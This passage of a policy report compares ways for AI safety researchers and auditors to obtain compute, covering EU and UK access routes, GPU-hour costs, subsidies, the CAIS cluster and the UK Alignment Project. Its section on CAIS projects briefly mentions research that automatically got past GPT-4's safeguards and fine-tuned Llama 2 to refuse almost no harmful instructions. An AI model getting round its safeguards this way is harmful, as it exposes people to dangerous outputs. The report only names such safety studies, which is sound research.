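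The ten-day figure for Large Scale comes from Stoehr's *AIF User Journey*, a presentation on the access routes that started in April 2025. It gives a single target range of 2 to 10 days for all three industry routes, and actual waits may be longer. An applicant who just misses a deadline also waits about two weeks for the next one.

Time on the three industry routes is free for small and medium-sized AI firms that use it for innovation, and the routes together can take up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time, according to the ADR Association (2025), a European AI, data and robotics group. Firms that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds startups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. Applicants must be based in an EU member state or in another country that takes part in the relevant EU programmes.

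The science route is slower because outside experts review the proposals. Awards last 6 months according to the ADR Association, but 12 according to Cordova Morey in another presentation on EuroHPC access. Both describe the deadlines as "bimonthly", so a researcher could wait three months for a decision if that means every two months, or about six weeks if it means twice a month. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, describes the route as one for AI projects funded by EU programmes, which would exclude a safety group that relies on private donations.

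Such a group can still apply through EuroHPC's general routes, which take projects from any field. These routes offer small development awards for writing and testing code, and regular awards for larger computations. The largest route, Extreme Scale, has two deadlines a year and a six-month review, so it is even slower than Maximize in the United States.

### The two systems compared

A small firm can get more compute, and get it faster, in the EU than in the UK. The EU's Fast Lane offers two and a half times as much compute as the UK's Rapid Access. Fast Lane aims to decide in four working days, while Rapid Access takes up to two weeks from application to access. These times are not quite equivalent, because EuroHPC counts only the days to approval, and a new user then needs an account on the machine. A European firm can also apply for more than 50,000 GPU-hours in any month of the year.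 In late 2026 a British firm has no general route to more than 30,000 GPU-hours, the size of a Rapid Access award with the 50% top-up.

University researchers who need little compute are better off in the UK. Universities have been AIRR's main users, and Gateway gives researchers 10,000 GPU-hours in about a month, regardless of who funds their other work. For larger projects, they depend on calls that open for a few weeks and may favour other subjects. A university group that decided in November 2026 to run a safety experiment of 100,000 GPU-hours would find no suitable call open. It could not split the experiment into ten Gateway projects, because UKRI requires each application to stand alone.

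The UK and the EU both treat public compute partly as industrial policy. UK applicants have to explain how their work serves national priorities, and the EU's quickest routes are for small companies developing products. Safety research qualifies in both systems when it also fits one of these purposes. An auditing startup fits more easily than a charity running the same tests, although the public would benefit equally from the results.

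Playground or Fast Lane would probably suit an urgent audit best, if the auditor runs a small company in an eligible country and can examine the model on a public machine. The wait of two to four working days is short enough to begin testing an openly released model in the week it appears. ACCESS decides about as quickly, with a median of less than a day, but its users must aim to publish. No British route is designed to be that fast, and a university auditor in the UK would still be waiting for Gateway after a European firm had used its first few thousand GPU-hours.

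## Who pays for shared compute, and what does an hour cost?

Even when a GPU-hour is free to the researcher, someone pays for the chips, electricity and staff. Most of that cost is the same whether or not anyone uses the machine, so the ways of paying for shared compute differ mainly in who bears the loss when GPUs sit idle.

### What an owned GPU-hour costs

The owner of a GPU can estimate the cost of an hour's use like this:

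cost per GPU-hour = (purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

The cost of an hour on a shared GPU depends on utilisation, the fraction of the year's 8,760 hours in which the GPU is in use. Suppose a GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000, last four years, and need $5,000 a year for power, cooling and repairs. The owner then spends an average of $15,000 a year, so each hour of use costs $2.14 at 80% utilisation and $4.28 at 40%.

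These figures are illustrative, but the purchase price is realistic. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post by a GPU rental company, lists a single H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, not including the server.

Utilisation affects the hourly cost more than a hardware discount does. At 80% utilisation, a 25% discount on the purchase price would lower the cost from $2.14 to $1.78, but a fall in utilisation to 60% would raise it to $2.85. Keeping the GPU for six years would lower it to $1.66, if people still wanted to use a chip that old.

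### Who loses when GPUs are idle

| Way of paying | What the user pays | Who bears the loss from idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| State funding | Nothing | The state |
| University recharge | An hourly rate meant to recover costs | The university, or its users if it raises the rate |
| Co-investment | The price of some nodes | The group that bought them |
| Consortium | A contribution from the user's institution | The members and their funders |
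| On-demand rental | An hourly price | The cloud provider |
| Reserved rental | A fixed sum for a period | The renter |
| Subsidised rental | Part of the rental price | The provider, unless the state buys hours in advance |

When the state provides free hours, researchers often have to wait for them. *Dutch science out for the count because of slow supercomputers* (DutchNews, 2025) reports a complaint from Luuk Visscher, a chemist at VU Amsterdam, that doctoral students in France or Finland get results in five minutes while Dutch ones may wait five days. He is probably comparing a good day abroad with a bad one at home. Long queues keep utilisation high, so a machine can look efficient in the state's accounts while its users lose days of work.

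Under recharge, a university buys the machine and bills research groups for using it. It has to set the rate before it knows how much they will use. Suppose each GPU costs $15,000 a year and the university expects 80% utilisation, so it charges $2.14 per GPU-hour to cover its costs. If utilisation is only 40%, it recovers half of the $15,000. Raising the rate to make up the difference may drive more users away.

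Wageningen University's *Tariffs* lists €0.45 per GPU-hour, plus small charges for processor cores and memory. A job with one GPU, eight cores and 64 gigabytes of memory would cost about €0.64 an hour. Groups can commit to a sum in advance, and the university deducts their charges from it. This presumably makes the university's income more predictable.

Some published rates are too low to pay for the hardware. UPPMAX, the computing centre at Uppsala University, charges 11.50 kronor (about $1.20) for an H100-hour and 2.75 kronor (about 29 cents) for an A100-hour, according to *Compute & Storage Resources for SLU*, a guide for Swedish researchers. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $19,000 in 2024. At that price, with the same running cost and four-year life as in the example, an A100-hour would cost $1.39 at 80% utilisation. The state or the university has probably already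 paid for most of UPPMAX's hardware.

Outsiders may pay more for shared compute. Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona charges institutions outside its group double, according to its 2026 rate list, UPF's *SCC*. Its own researchers pay about €0.17 for a unit of GPU computing. UPF's *Scientific Computing Core Facility* explains that the university counts units by cores or by 8-gigabyte blocks of memory, whichever is larger. A GPU job with 16 cores and 128 gigabytes would use 16 units an hour, which costs €2.73 inside the group and €5.45 outside it. An independent auditor could find it cheaper to rent commercially than from a nearby university.

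A user who wants guaranteed capacity usually has to pay for any time it sits idle. Sigma2, Norway's national provider, bills ordinary jobs for recorded use but bills a reservation for all the reserved time, however little the customer uses, according to its *User contribution model (Pricing)*.

Co-investment shifts the risk further towards the user. A research group pays for nodes in a larger cluster, the operator houses and runs them, and the group's jobs run first on those nodes. The terms vary. At Michigan State University, groups that bought in keep a minimum priority, while contributors to the Kempner cluster get a larger share but no priority.

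If a group pays all the costs of eight GPUs in a shared cluster and keeps them busy 40% of the time, each hour it uses costs $4.28. If other people's interruptible jobs fill another 40%, the cost per hour of useful work falls to $2.14, but the group saves nothing unless the operator pays some of the costs. Co-investment is good value for the university as a whole, but it makes sense for the group mainly if getting GPUs promptly is worth the extra money.

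### Empire AI

A consortium lets institutions buy a machine that none of them could afford alone. Empire AI originally planned for more than $400 million in funding, according to CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York. The state would provide $250 million in capital, the State University of New York (SUNY) would provide $25 million over ten years, and the founding institutions and private partners would provide more than $125 million.

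A 2025 expansion added $90 million of state capital and $50 million from new members, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025). The article also lists $25 million from SUNY over ten years, which may already be counted in the first plan. If so, the announced sums total about $540 million, 63% of it state capital. That total is consistent with the "more than $500 million" in SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

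The first machine, Alpha, was a gift from the Simons Foundation, whose Flatiron Institute is one of Empire AI's ten members. Beta cost $40 million and has eleven times Alpha's training capacity. More than 300 projects were waiting to use it when it fully opened in August 2026. Empire AI had expected to finish the permanent centre in Buffalo, which will house Gamma, by the end of 2026, but SUNY now gives the end of 2027.

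The consortium is a non-profit corporation with its own bylaws, according to SUNY's announcement of its founding. Its board has 14 voting members and two advisory members, including state representatives, representatives of the member institutions and outside experts. The chairman, Tom Secunda, is also a donor. Each member institution contributes money and receives an equal yearly allocation of computing time, so a university whose researchers use little of it has paid for hours it did not need. Other members can use some of that time through the free, interruptible queue.

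Empire AI's GPUs are unlikely to sit idle soon, because 300 projects are waiting. Its members distribute the hours, so a safety non-profit in New York would probably need a partner at one of them.

### State subsidies for rental

In India and Canada, private providers buy the machines and compete for customers, and the government pays part of the bill. Britain also buys commercial compute time for firms through its cloud pilot, within the legal limits on subsidies.

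Startups, researchers, universities and government agencies in India can apply for shared compute through a national portal run by IndiaAI, a government programme. According to IndiaAI, applicants draft a bill from a list of rates and request a subsidy, and a committee decides on the request. The Press Information Bureau counted more than 38,000 GPUs in February 2026, available at ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour.

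Some chips cost more than that. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists eight A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour on demand in March 2026, or nearly ₹400 each. This seems to be the price before the subsidy, which normally covers 40%, so the user would pay about ₹240 an hour per chip. The ₹65 figure is presumably an average that includes cheaper chips or longer commitments.

Developers in India can get a 100% subsidy for training a foundation model, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Testing a finished model would probably fall under the 40% subsidy for inference (running trained models). An Indian auditor would then pay 60% of the compute price to test a model, even if its developer had paid nothing for the compute used to train it.

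Outlook Business put the subsidies paid so far at about ₹112 crore (₹1.12 billion). That is about 1% of the programme's total budget, which Business Standard (2026) puts at more than ₹10,000 crore, though the budget also covers other uses. The number of GPUs on offer is therefore a poor guide to how many people use them through the scheme.

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund reimburses companies for part of their cloud computing costs. In November 2026 the government raised its share to 80% for companies that use Canadian-owned providers, and it covers up to 50% for those that use other providers, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. The fund now has C$1 billion, up from C$300 million, and supports projects with compute costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. A new call for health and life sciences runs until 4 January 2027.

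The difference in subsidy rates strongly favours Canadian-owned providers. On a C$500,000 bill, a firm pays C$100,000 itself if the provider is Canadian-owned and C$250,000 if it is foreign-owned. A Canadian-owned provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much as a foreign one before the firm paid more. Some of the subsidy, which is meant to make compute cheaper for users, may go to providers as higher prices.

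Few safety auditors would qualify, because the fund is limited to for-profit companies that have fewer than 500 employees, are developing AI products, and have revenue or substantial investment. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), which set out the federal industry department's terms for the first call, required a company to pay its provider before claiming the money back. The department aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the deadline. That call closed in July 2025, and ISED's *Government of Canada supports 44 Canadian companies using AI to transform industries* (2026) announced the first 44 awards in May 2026. By November the fund had supported 89 companies, while AI minister Evan Solomon recalled 1,500 requests.

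A reimbursement scheme leaves the risk of idle machines with the provider, or with a customer who has reserved them. The Canadian government may take on that risk. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon describes agreements in which the government would buy compute and resell it to Canadian companies, so it would lose money on any hours it could not sell. He also mentions guarantees to support building new capacity, but the government has not chosen between these options.

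### Snellius, a mixture of models

The Dutch national supercomputer, Snellius, combines several of these arrangements. SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, operates it. According to Computer Weekly, the machine cost €20 million, of which the government paid €18 million and SURF the rest. Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop (2026), in *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing*, list four ways to get time on it:

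- **Grants.** SURF handles small requests, and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) evaluates large ones.
- **Direct contracts.** A university or other institution signs a contract with SURF for its own people.
- **European programmes.** SURF hosts the Dutch centre that helps users with European supercomputing.
- **Co-investment.** An organisation puts money into the machine itself. Lane and colleagues do not give the terms.

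The contracts make small projects easy to start. Any researcher or master's student at VU Amsterdam can request Snellius time on a form, and the university's *Costs and Getting Access* (2026) recommends starting with 50,000 billing units. The university has a limited total, so it sends projects that need more than about a million units to NWO. SURF's *Access to compute services* recommends direct access for teaching and for research with long-term needs, which are poorly suited to competitive grants.

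Who bears the risk of paying for idle time depends on the route. The state bears it for grants, because it has already paid for the hours. A university with a contract presumably bears it for the amount it agreed to buy, and a co-investor bears it for the money it has invested in hardware. The risk is small while demand is high, and in 2024 SURF processed requests for time on Snellius from 992 research projects.

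Replacing the machine is a bigger problem. SURF planned to replace it after five years, which would mean setting aside €4 million a year, but users with grants pay nothing towards this. The Netherlands therefore depends on a new government grant for each machine, and DutchNews reports that investment in research computing has stalled since 2019. Charging users the full cost would have built up a replacement fund, but researchers without money would have lost access.

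### What rental costs in 2026

GPU rental became more expensive in 2026. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, checked providers' price lists on 10 October and found increases at several. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had raised its prepaid rate by 15% since August, and Lambda, a smaller provider, was charging $3.99 an hour for an H100, up from $2.99 in 2025.

Long contracts cost less per hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks their prices in an index it launched with *The Great GPU Shortage*. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*.

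| Rented H100 | Price per GPU-hour | Utilisation above which owning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | Any, if the need lasts four years |
| Lambda, October 2026 | $3.99 | 43% |
| Runpod, October 2026 | $3.99 | 43% |
| AWS, prepaid block, October 2026 | $5.97 | 29% |
| AWS, on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | 25% |

The last column uses the illustrative $15,000 a year. Under the one-year contract, the renter pays for every hour, used or not, so at 80% utilisation the $2.35 rate works out to $2.94 per hour of use, compared with $2.14 for the owned GPU.

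*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a much lower figure, a median of $1.60 in November for chips first sold between 2020 and 2023. That group includes the H100, the A100 and cheaper models, and the median covers whatever 75 providers advertised that month, so it is not the price of an H100. The index is more useful for showing how fast old hardware loses value, since the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 in two years.

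Price rises can leave a research budget short. A project that budgeted $100,000 for about 33,000 GPU-hours on Lambda's H100s at the 2025 price would now get 25,000. Harrison estimated in 2025 that 20,000 H100-hours, the average project's allocation at Empire AI, would cost about $80,000 on AWS. At AWS's October 2026 on-demand rate, they would cost $138,000.

Being able to pay does not guarantee access either. The Technology Express reported that on-demand capacity for all types of chip had sold out in the spring, and that existing customers were keeping their machines even as prices rose. An auditor who planned to rent GPUs in the week of a model's release could have found none available.

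### What the price leaves out

The cost formula leaves out staff, often the largest omission for a small group. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds 33 cents to each GPU-hour if she looks after 64 GPUs at 80% utilisation, but $2.68, more than the hardware and electricity together, if she looks after only eight. Academic groups that leave the upkeep to graduate students avoid this expense.

Public centres may also charge separately for expert help. An hour of consulting at UPPMAX costs 800 kronor, the same as 70 hours on an H100. The Austrian national computing centre charges each project a set-up fee and arranges extended support separately (ASC, 2025).

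Storage also costs extra. Wageningen charges €100 per terabyte per year without backup and €150 with it, so a project that keeps 20 terabytes of model checkpoints for three months would pay €500 or €750. At Wageningen, €500 would buy about 1,100 GPU-hours, not counting the charges for cores and memory. UPPMAX sells one kind of storage only in 50-terabyte blocks for at least four years, and the smallest purchase costs 100,000 kronor.

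Commercial clouds often also charge for moving data out. The fee matters most at the end of a project, when researchers want to copy their results or move to another provider. According to its guide, Canada's programme covers storage but not data transfer fees or support plans, so it pays a smaller share of a project's total cloud costs than the advertised percentage.

### Credits that work with only one provider

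Cloud credits are prepaid or donated money that a project can spend only on one provider's machines. How much compute they buy depends on the provider. Ten thousand dollars buys about 1,450 H100-hours on AWS at the on-demand rate but 2,500 at Lambda, so AWS credits are worth considerably less than the same amount at Lambda to a project that only needs GPUs.

Credits also make it harder to leave the provider that donated them. A team stores its data with the provider, writes scripts for its services and learns its tools. If the team moves when the credits run out, it has to pay to transfer the data and rewrite some of its software. Staying at full price may be cheaper in the short run, and companies that donate credits presumably know this. Safety projects can limit the problem by writing portable software and keeping a copy of important data elsewhere.

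*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, proposes vouchers that users could redeem on any private cloud with open software interfaces. In return, users would have to release their models and datasets openly. Letting users choose a provider would put downward pressure on prices, but the release condition would exclude most audits of unreleased models. A funder could drop that condition for audit vouchers.

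### When to rent and when to own

Renting is cheaper for short or irregular work. An auditor who needs eight H100s for 30 days would pay about $23,000 at Lambda or $40,000 on AWS. Buying them at $40,000 each would cost $320,000. Over four years, buying is cheaper than renting from Lambda if the auditor needs the GPUs for more than about five months a year, not counting the cost of maintenance staff.

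Whether to buy or rent depends on how long the GPUs are needed as well as how busy they are. At 80% utilisation and Lambda's price, a buyer recovers the $40,000 after about 21 months, or sooner if the GPUs resell well. A safety group with one year of funding should probably rent, even if it expects to keep its GPUs busy every night. Owning would protect it from another price rise, but if rents fell, it would be left with old chips to sell.

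Many groups need a few GPUs all the time and many more occasionally. A group might use eight throughout the year and 64 for a single two-week experiment. Owning all 64 would cost $960,000 a year. Owning eight and renting the other 56 from Lambda for two weeks would cost about $195,000, if Lambda had 56 free at the right time. A place on a shared public machine could replace the rental and save another $75,000, but the group would have to wait its turn.

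## What compute is reserved for AI safety research?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. In an early online discussion, one asked others whether they would use a shared cluster independent of any university. Small groups were spending many hours maintaining their own servers, and university rules made it slow to buy hardware and hard to offer engineers good salaries. An independent organisation could pay engineers more and spread the maintenance over many GPUs.

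Another participant advised against building a cluster. Google already gave researchers free time on its own AI chips through its TPU Research Cloud programme, but they had to pay for the accompanying storage and ordinary servers. The participant said many could not find $500 a month for these and so gave up chip time worth more than $50,000 a month. On those figures, each dollar a funder spent on these bills would give researchers about $100 worth of chip time.

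The first researcher accepted this for the short term but worried that Google could end its programme at any time. The other replied that if it did, researchers would be no worse off than before, whereas a cluster would become more outdated every year. That is a fair answer for someone who can put a project aside for a few months, but less so for an auditor halfway through a set of tests.

### The Center for AI Safety cluster

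The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, offers safety researchers free time on a computing cluster. The machines are part of Oracle's commercial cloud, but CAIS reserves them for safety work. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 32 nodes with eight A100 GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in total. CAIS gave the same total in September, November and December 2025. The number 80 in some of its descriptions is each GPU's memory in gigabytes, not the number of GPUs.

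If every GPU ran all year, the cluster would supply about 2.2 million A100-hours. That is a little over 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply, counting an H100-hour as two A100-hours. It is still expensive for a charity. At the price Khandelwal and colleagues found for a five-year reservation on Amazon's cloud, 32 such nodes would cost about $4.2 million a year. Oracle may charge CAIS much less, but the machines are rented, so the cluster needs continued funding to stay open.

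The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approves each project on its cluster in advance and can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something else. Its *New Project Approval Form* bars researchers from using the cluster to improve AI models in general, even if the models become safer as a result. For example, a method that made a model more accurate at everything, and so less likely to give dangerous medical advice, would not qualify. CAIS particularly wants work on transparency and on making language models resist attacks.

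Approved projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. Their access lasts for one or two four-month periods, which end in February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three major conferences. The project's leader reports on the research at the end of each period. Teams that want more time submit a proposal, which CAIS judges partly by what they have already produced on the cluster. Early-career researchers and people on training programmes usually get access to only some of the nodes.

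The scheduler ranks jobs by size, waiting time and the group's recent use. Large jobs rank lower, the reverse of Slurm's usual setting. Jobs need staff approval to run for more than 48 hours. Staff can also move a job up the queue, but they may be unable to reserve GPUs in the weeks before a conference deadline, when demand is highest.

These rules suit evaluation runs better than long training runs. The earlier series of 600 half-hour tests, each on eight GPUs, would take about 38 hours on a quarter of the cluster, and testers could submit it as hundreds of small jobs. Training Khandelwal and colleagues' largest model on eight A100s would need 39 jobs in a row or an exception from staff.

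Very large models pose a different problem because they do not fit on one node. The eight GPUs in a node have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs four nodes just to answer a question. The scheduler would rank that job lower because of its size. Smaller open models fit easily, and CAIS keeps copies of the popular ones on the cluster so that teams do not have to download their own.

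### Who has used the CAIS cluster

WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud*, an undated case study, reports more than 200 users, six times as many as 18 months earlier. WEKA supplies the cluster's storage software, so it has a commercial reason to choose a flattering figure. If the figure is right, the cluster has about 1.3 GPUs per user. An academic in the 2024 survey typically had four for a few days at a time, but CAIS users can also use many GPUs at once when others are not using them.

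CAIS lists about 50 projects that used the cluster and more than a dozen professors it has supported, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and KAIST in South Korea. One team found an automatic way to get round the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another built a lie detector that asks a language model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A third spent a few hundred dollars further training Llama 2, Meta's open model, after which it refused less than 1% of harmful instructions. Two projects used machine learning to find Android malware and software flaws, so CAIS seems to interpret safety fairly broadly.

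It is hard to tell how much of this work depended on the cluster. An experiment that costs a few hundred dollars could run on rented GPUs, although the team may have run many others first. CAIS lists the projects but not the GPU-hours each one used, and nobody has compared its users with similar researchers who had to find compute elsewhere.

The cluster is now largely closed to new groups. By September 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was accepting outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. In November the application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone, and CAIS said the cluster was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. In the July 2026 version of *Getting Started*, CAIS tells users to have their project's leader contact an administrator. This is probably how existing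 groups add members, so it is only weak evidence that the cluster has reopened.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It offered grants, venture capital for companies and up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

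Grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers in any country can apply. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists universities, non-profits and companies as eligible. Independent researchers can also apply, and the institute may find an organisation to handle the money for them. The fund is therefore more open to them than ACCESS or the British public machines, which require an institutional email address.

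The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the fund's first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen, as it reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total.

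Credits worth £5 million would buy just under a million H100-hours at AWS's on-demand price in October 2026, assuming $1.33 to the pound. Shared equally among 60 projects, the credits would give each about 16,000 hours, enough to train Khandelwal and colleagues' largest model two and a half times. The CAIS cluster supplies roughly as much computing in a year as the full £5 million would buy.

An equal split would make little sense, however. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives affect the behaviour of AI systems and probably need few GPUs. A team at Stanford is testing a new way of training models and wants to try it at a larger scale. The institute has not said how much of the £27 million was cash and how much was compute.

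### How grantees get compute

Applicants to the Alignment Project asked for compute as part of their budget. They first gave a rough estimate and a justification in at most 200 words. If shortlisted, they spent four weeks refining the proposal with a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, then submitted a detailed budget. An independent panel assessed it, and each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. Decisions were due eight to ten weeks after the first deadline, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

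Applicants to the Alignment Project could request dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety and the request was proportionate to the project. This could help a team working with a confidential model. A month before the deadline, applicants still did not know how they would receive AWS credits. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) promises details "in due course".

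A project can also rent GPUs with its grant money under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, which rules out buying equipment for long-term use. For smaller purchases, a project can claim only the value the equipment loses during the project. A group that bought a GPU for £30,000 and could resell it for £20,000 at the end could claim £10,000.

Two other rules make renting riskier. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so the group's host has to cover the cloud bill first, which is easy for a university but hard for a small charity. Applicants also cannot include a contingency sum, although rental prices can rise a lot during a project. A group that runs short could ask for more money but might not get it.

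A group with credits has no bill to pay until they run out. But if the provider sets the credits' value in dollars or pounds, as cloud companies normally do, they buy less compute when prices rise.

### What happened to the second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first awards, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. In March 2026, its *Our priority research areas* still listed summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, however, the institute said in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

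The institute gives no reason. Lack of interest is unlikely, since there were more than 800 applications. The institute may have spent most of the £27 million on the first 60 projects, or its staff may be busy supporting them, since an institute researcher sponsors each one.

The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered universities and non-profits grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the fund could provide compute in some cases. Researchers could not count on compute when planning their work, so this was a weaker offer than the Alignment Project's.

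### Priority access for the UK's own institute

The AI Security Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the UK government set up in 2023. In November that year, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* promised the taskforce priority access to AIRR. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the same month, and the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised it the same access.

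Neither document defines priority access or gives a number of hours. Priority access could mean a place at the front of the queue, a fixed share of the machine, or a right to interrupt other people's jobs. These differ greatly in value. A fixed share of 5% of Isambard-AI would be 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, about twice what the CAIS cluster supplies after adjusting for Isambard-AI's faster chips. A place at the front of the queue could give the institute much more than a fixed share would in a busy month, but nothing when it had no jobs to run.

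There is also little evidence of what compute the institute has used. Its recruitment text mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no figures. The promise of priority access was made before most of the hardware was available. Isambard-AI was due to open in summer 2024, so for the first months the institute could have had priority only on Dawn, the smaller machine at Cambridge.

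The institute may need less public compute than the promise suggests, because it expected AI companies to give it early access to their models, which it could test on the companies' chips. It would need its own GPUs mainly to study open models, train models for experiments, or examine a company's model on a government machine.

Outside researchers do not get the same priority as the institute. Its grantees were offered credits from Amazon, even though the government owns two AI supercomputers. This is probably because AIRR's general routes are for British organisations, while the Alignment Project funds people worldwide. A British safety researcher without a grant has to apply for AIRR time like any other applicant.

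### Compute donated by companies

Amazon's offer of up to £5 million is the clearest case of a company giving compute for outside safety research. The offer has no minimum, so Amazon could provide far less and still keep its promise.

Other companies support the Alignment Project in ways that are harder to price. When the fund started, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that both AWS and Anthropic would provide compute, whereas the government mentioned only AWS. The institute now also offers grantees "API credits", which pay for using a finished model over the internet. It does not name the models or say how much each project can have, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all back the fund and sell access to models.

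API credits suit researchers who want to study how a commercial model behaves. They are of little use for interpretability, or for any experiment that changes the model in ways the provider does not allow. A project that involves both kinds of work would need both API credits and GPUs.

Companies also donate cloud time and model services through the NAIRR pilot in the United States. The pilot supports many kinds of AI research, so safety projects compete with other projects.

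A company that donates machine time loses little if the chips would otherwise be idle, but it loses a paying customer if they are fully booked. On-demand GPUs sold out in the spring of 2026, so donated time became more expensive for companies just as researchers needed it more. Amazon's promise is capped in pounds, which gives grantees some protection, but credits help little when there are no GPUs to rent.

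### How the four arrangements compare

| | Compute | Time to get it | Open to new outside groups in late 2026? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | 256 A100s, or 2.2 million GPU-hours a year | No published decision time | Probably only to Schmidt Sciences grantees, if at all | CAIS, its funders or Oracle |
| Alignment Project | Up to £5 million in AWS credits, plus what grants buy | 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline in the first round | No | The institute and its funders |
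| Priority access to AIRR | No published amount | No published time | No; for the institute only | The government |
| Company credits | Set by each donor | Depends on the programme | Yes, through NAIRR for eligible US researchers | Each donor |

Researchers who already have a CAIS account can start soonest. They can submit a job today, free and with no limit on hours, and ask staff for help if it gets stuck in the queue. Researchers without an account will probably get GPUs faster from a general programme, because the reserved machines have had very little room for newcomers. A safety researcher at an American university should probably apply to ACCESS first.

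The institute's priority access appears the most secure, because the state owns the machines and has its own reasons to test dangerous models. But it depends on a policy that a government can change, and the government that made the promise left office in 2024. An Alignment Project grant is secure only for the length of the project it funds, which can be as short as four months, and the group then has to find another funder. CAIS also renews access for only a few months at a time, although a productive team can presumably expect to keep it.

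The arrangements depend on fewer donors than the table might suggest. Schmidt Sciences backs the Alignment Project, and for a time researchers could use the CAIS cluster only if they had a Schmidt Sciences grant. A safety group that Schmidt Sciences turned down during that time could not have used the cluster, and might also have lost its chance of compute from the Alignment Project. CAIS relies on Oracle's machines and the Alignment Project on Amazon's, so both would suffer if commercial clouds became much more expensive.

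Researchers depend most on AI developers when they use API credits. If a company withdraws or changes a model during a study, the researcher may be unable to repeat the tests. Cloud credits for open models carry less risk, because another provider can run the same model. Companies may also have some influence over which projects are chosen, since each funder in the Alignment Project can judge applications by its own criteria. This matters more to researchers who want to study a funder's own models than to those working on mathematical theory.

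Almost all the figures on these arrangements come from the organisations that run them or from their suppliers. CAIS chose which projects to list, WEKA counted the users of its customer's cluster, and the AI Security Institute reported on its own grants. The count of 60 awards is easy to check against the published list of grantees, but it measures money given out, not research done. CAIS could easily provide better evidence because its scheduler already records each group's use. It could publish the GPU-hours behind each paper and the hours that people requested but did not get.

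## How much compute do safety experiments and audits need?

A researcher can estimate the compute for an experiment from the size of the model, the amount of text it will process and the speed of the chips. These estimates are fairly accurate for well-tuned training runs and much rougher for evaluation runs. Auditors of commercial models usually pay by the amount of text, so a budget in GPU-hours may leave out most of their costs.

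### Two rules of thumb

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers commonly use two approximations:

operations to train a model = 6 × parameters × tokens

operations to run a model = 2 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2. Training also involves working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This adds about four operations per parameter per token, which gives the 6.

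Dividing the operations by the speed of the GPU gives the time. In a well-run job, an H100 can manage about 4 × 10^14 (400 trillion) useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens then works out as follows:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 9.6 × 10^20 operations

9.6 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.4 million seconds, or about 670 GPU-hours

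| Task | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 29 |
| Run a 70-billion-parameter model for 1 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^20 | 97 |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10^20 | 670 |
| Run a trillion-parameter model for 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10^21 | 1,400 |
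| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^22 | 67,000 |

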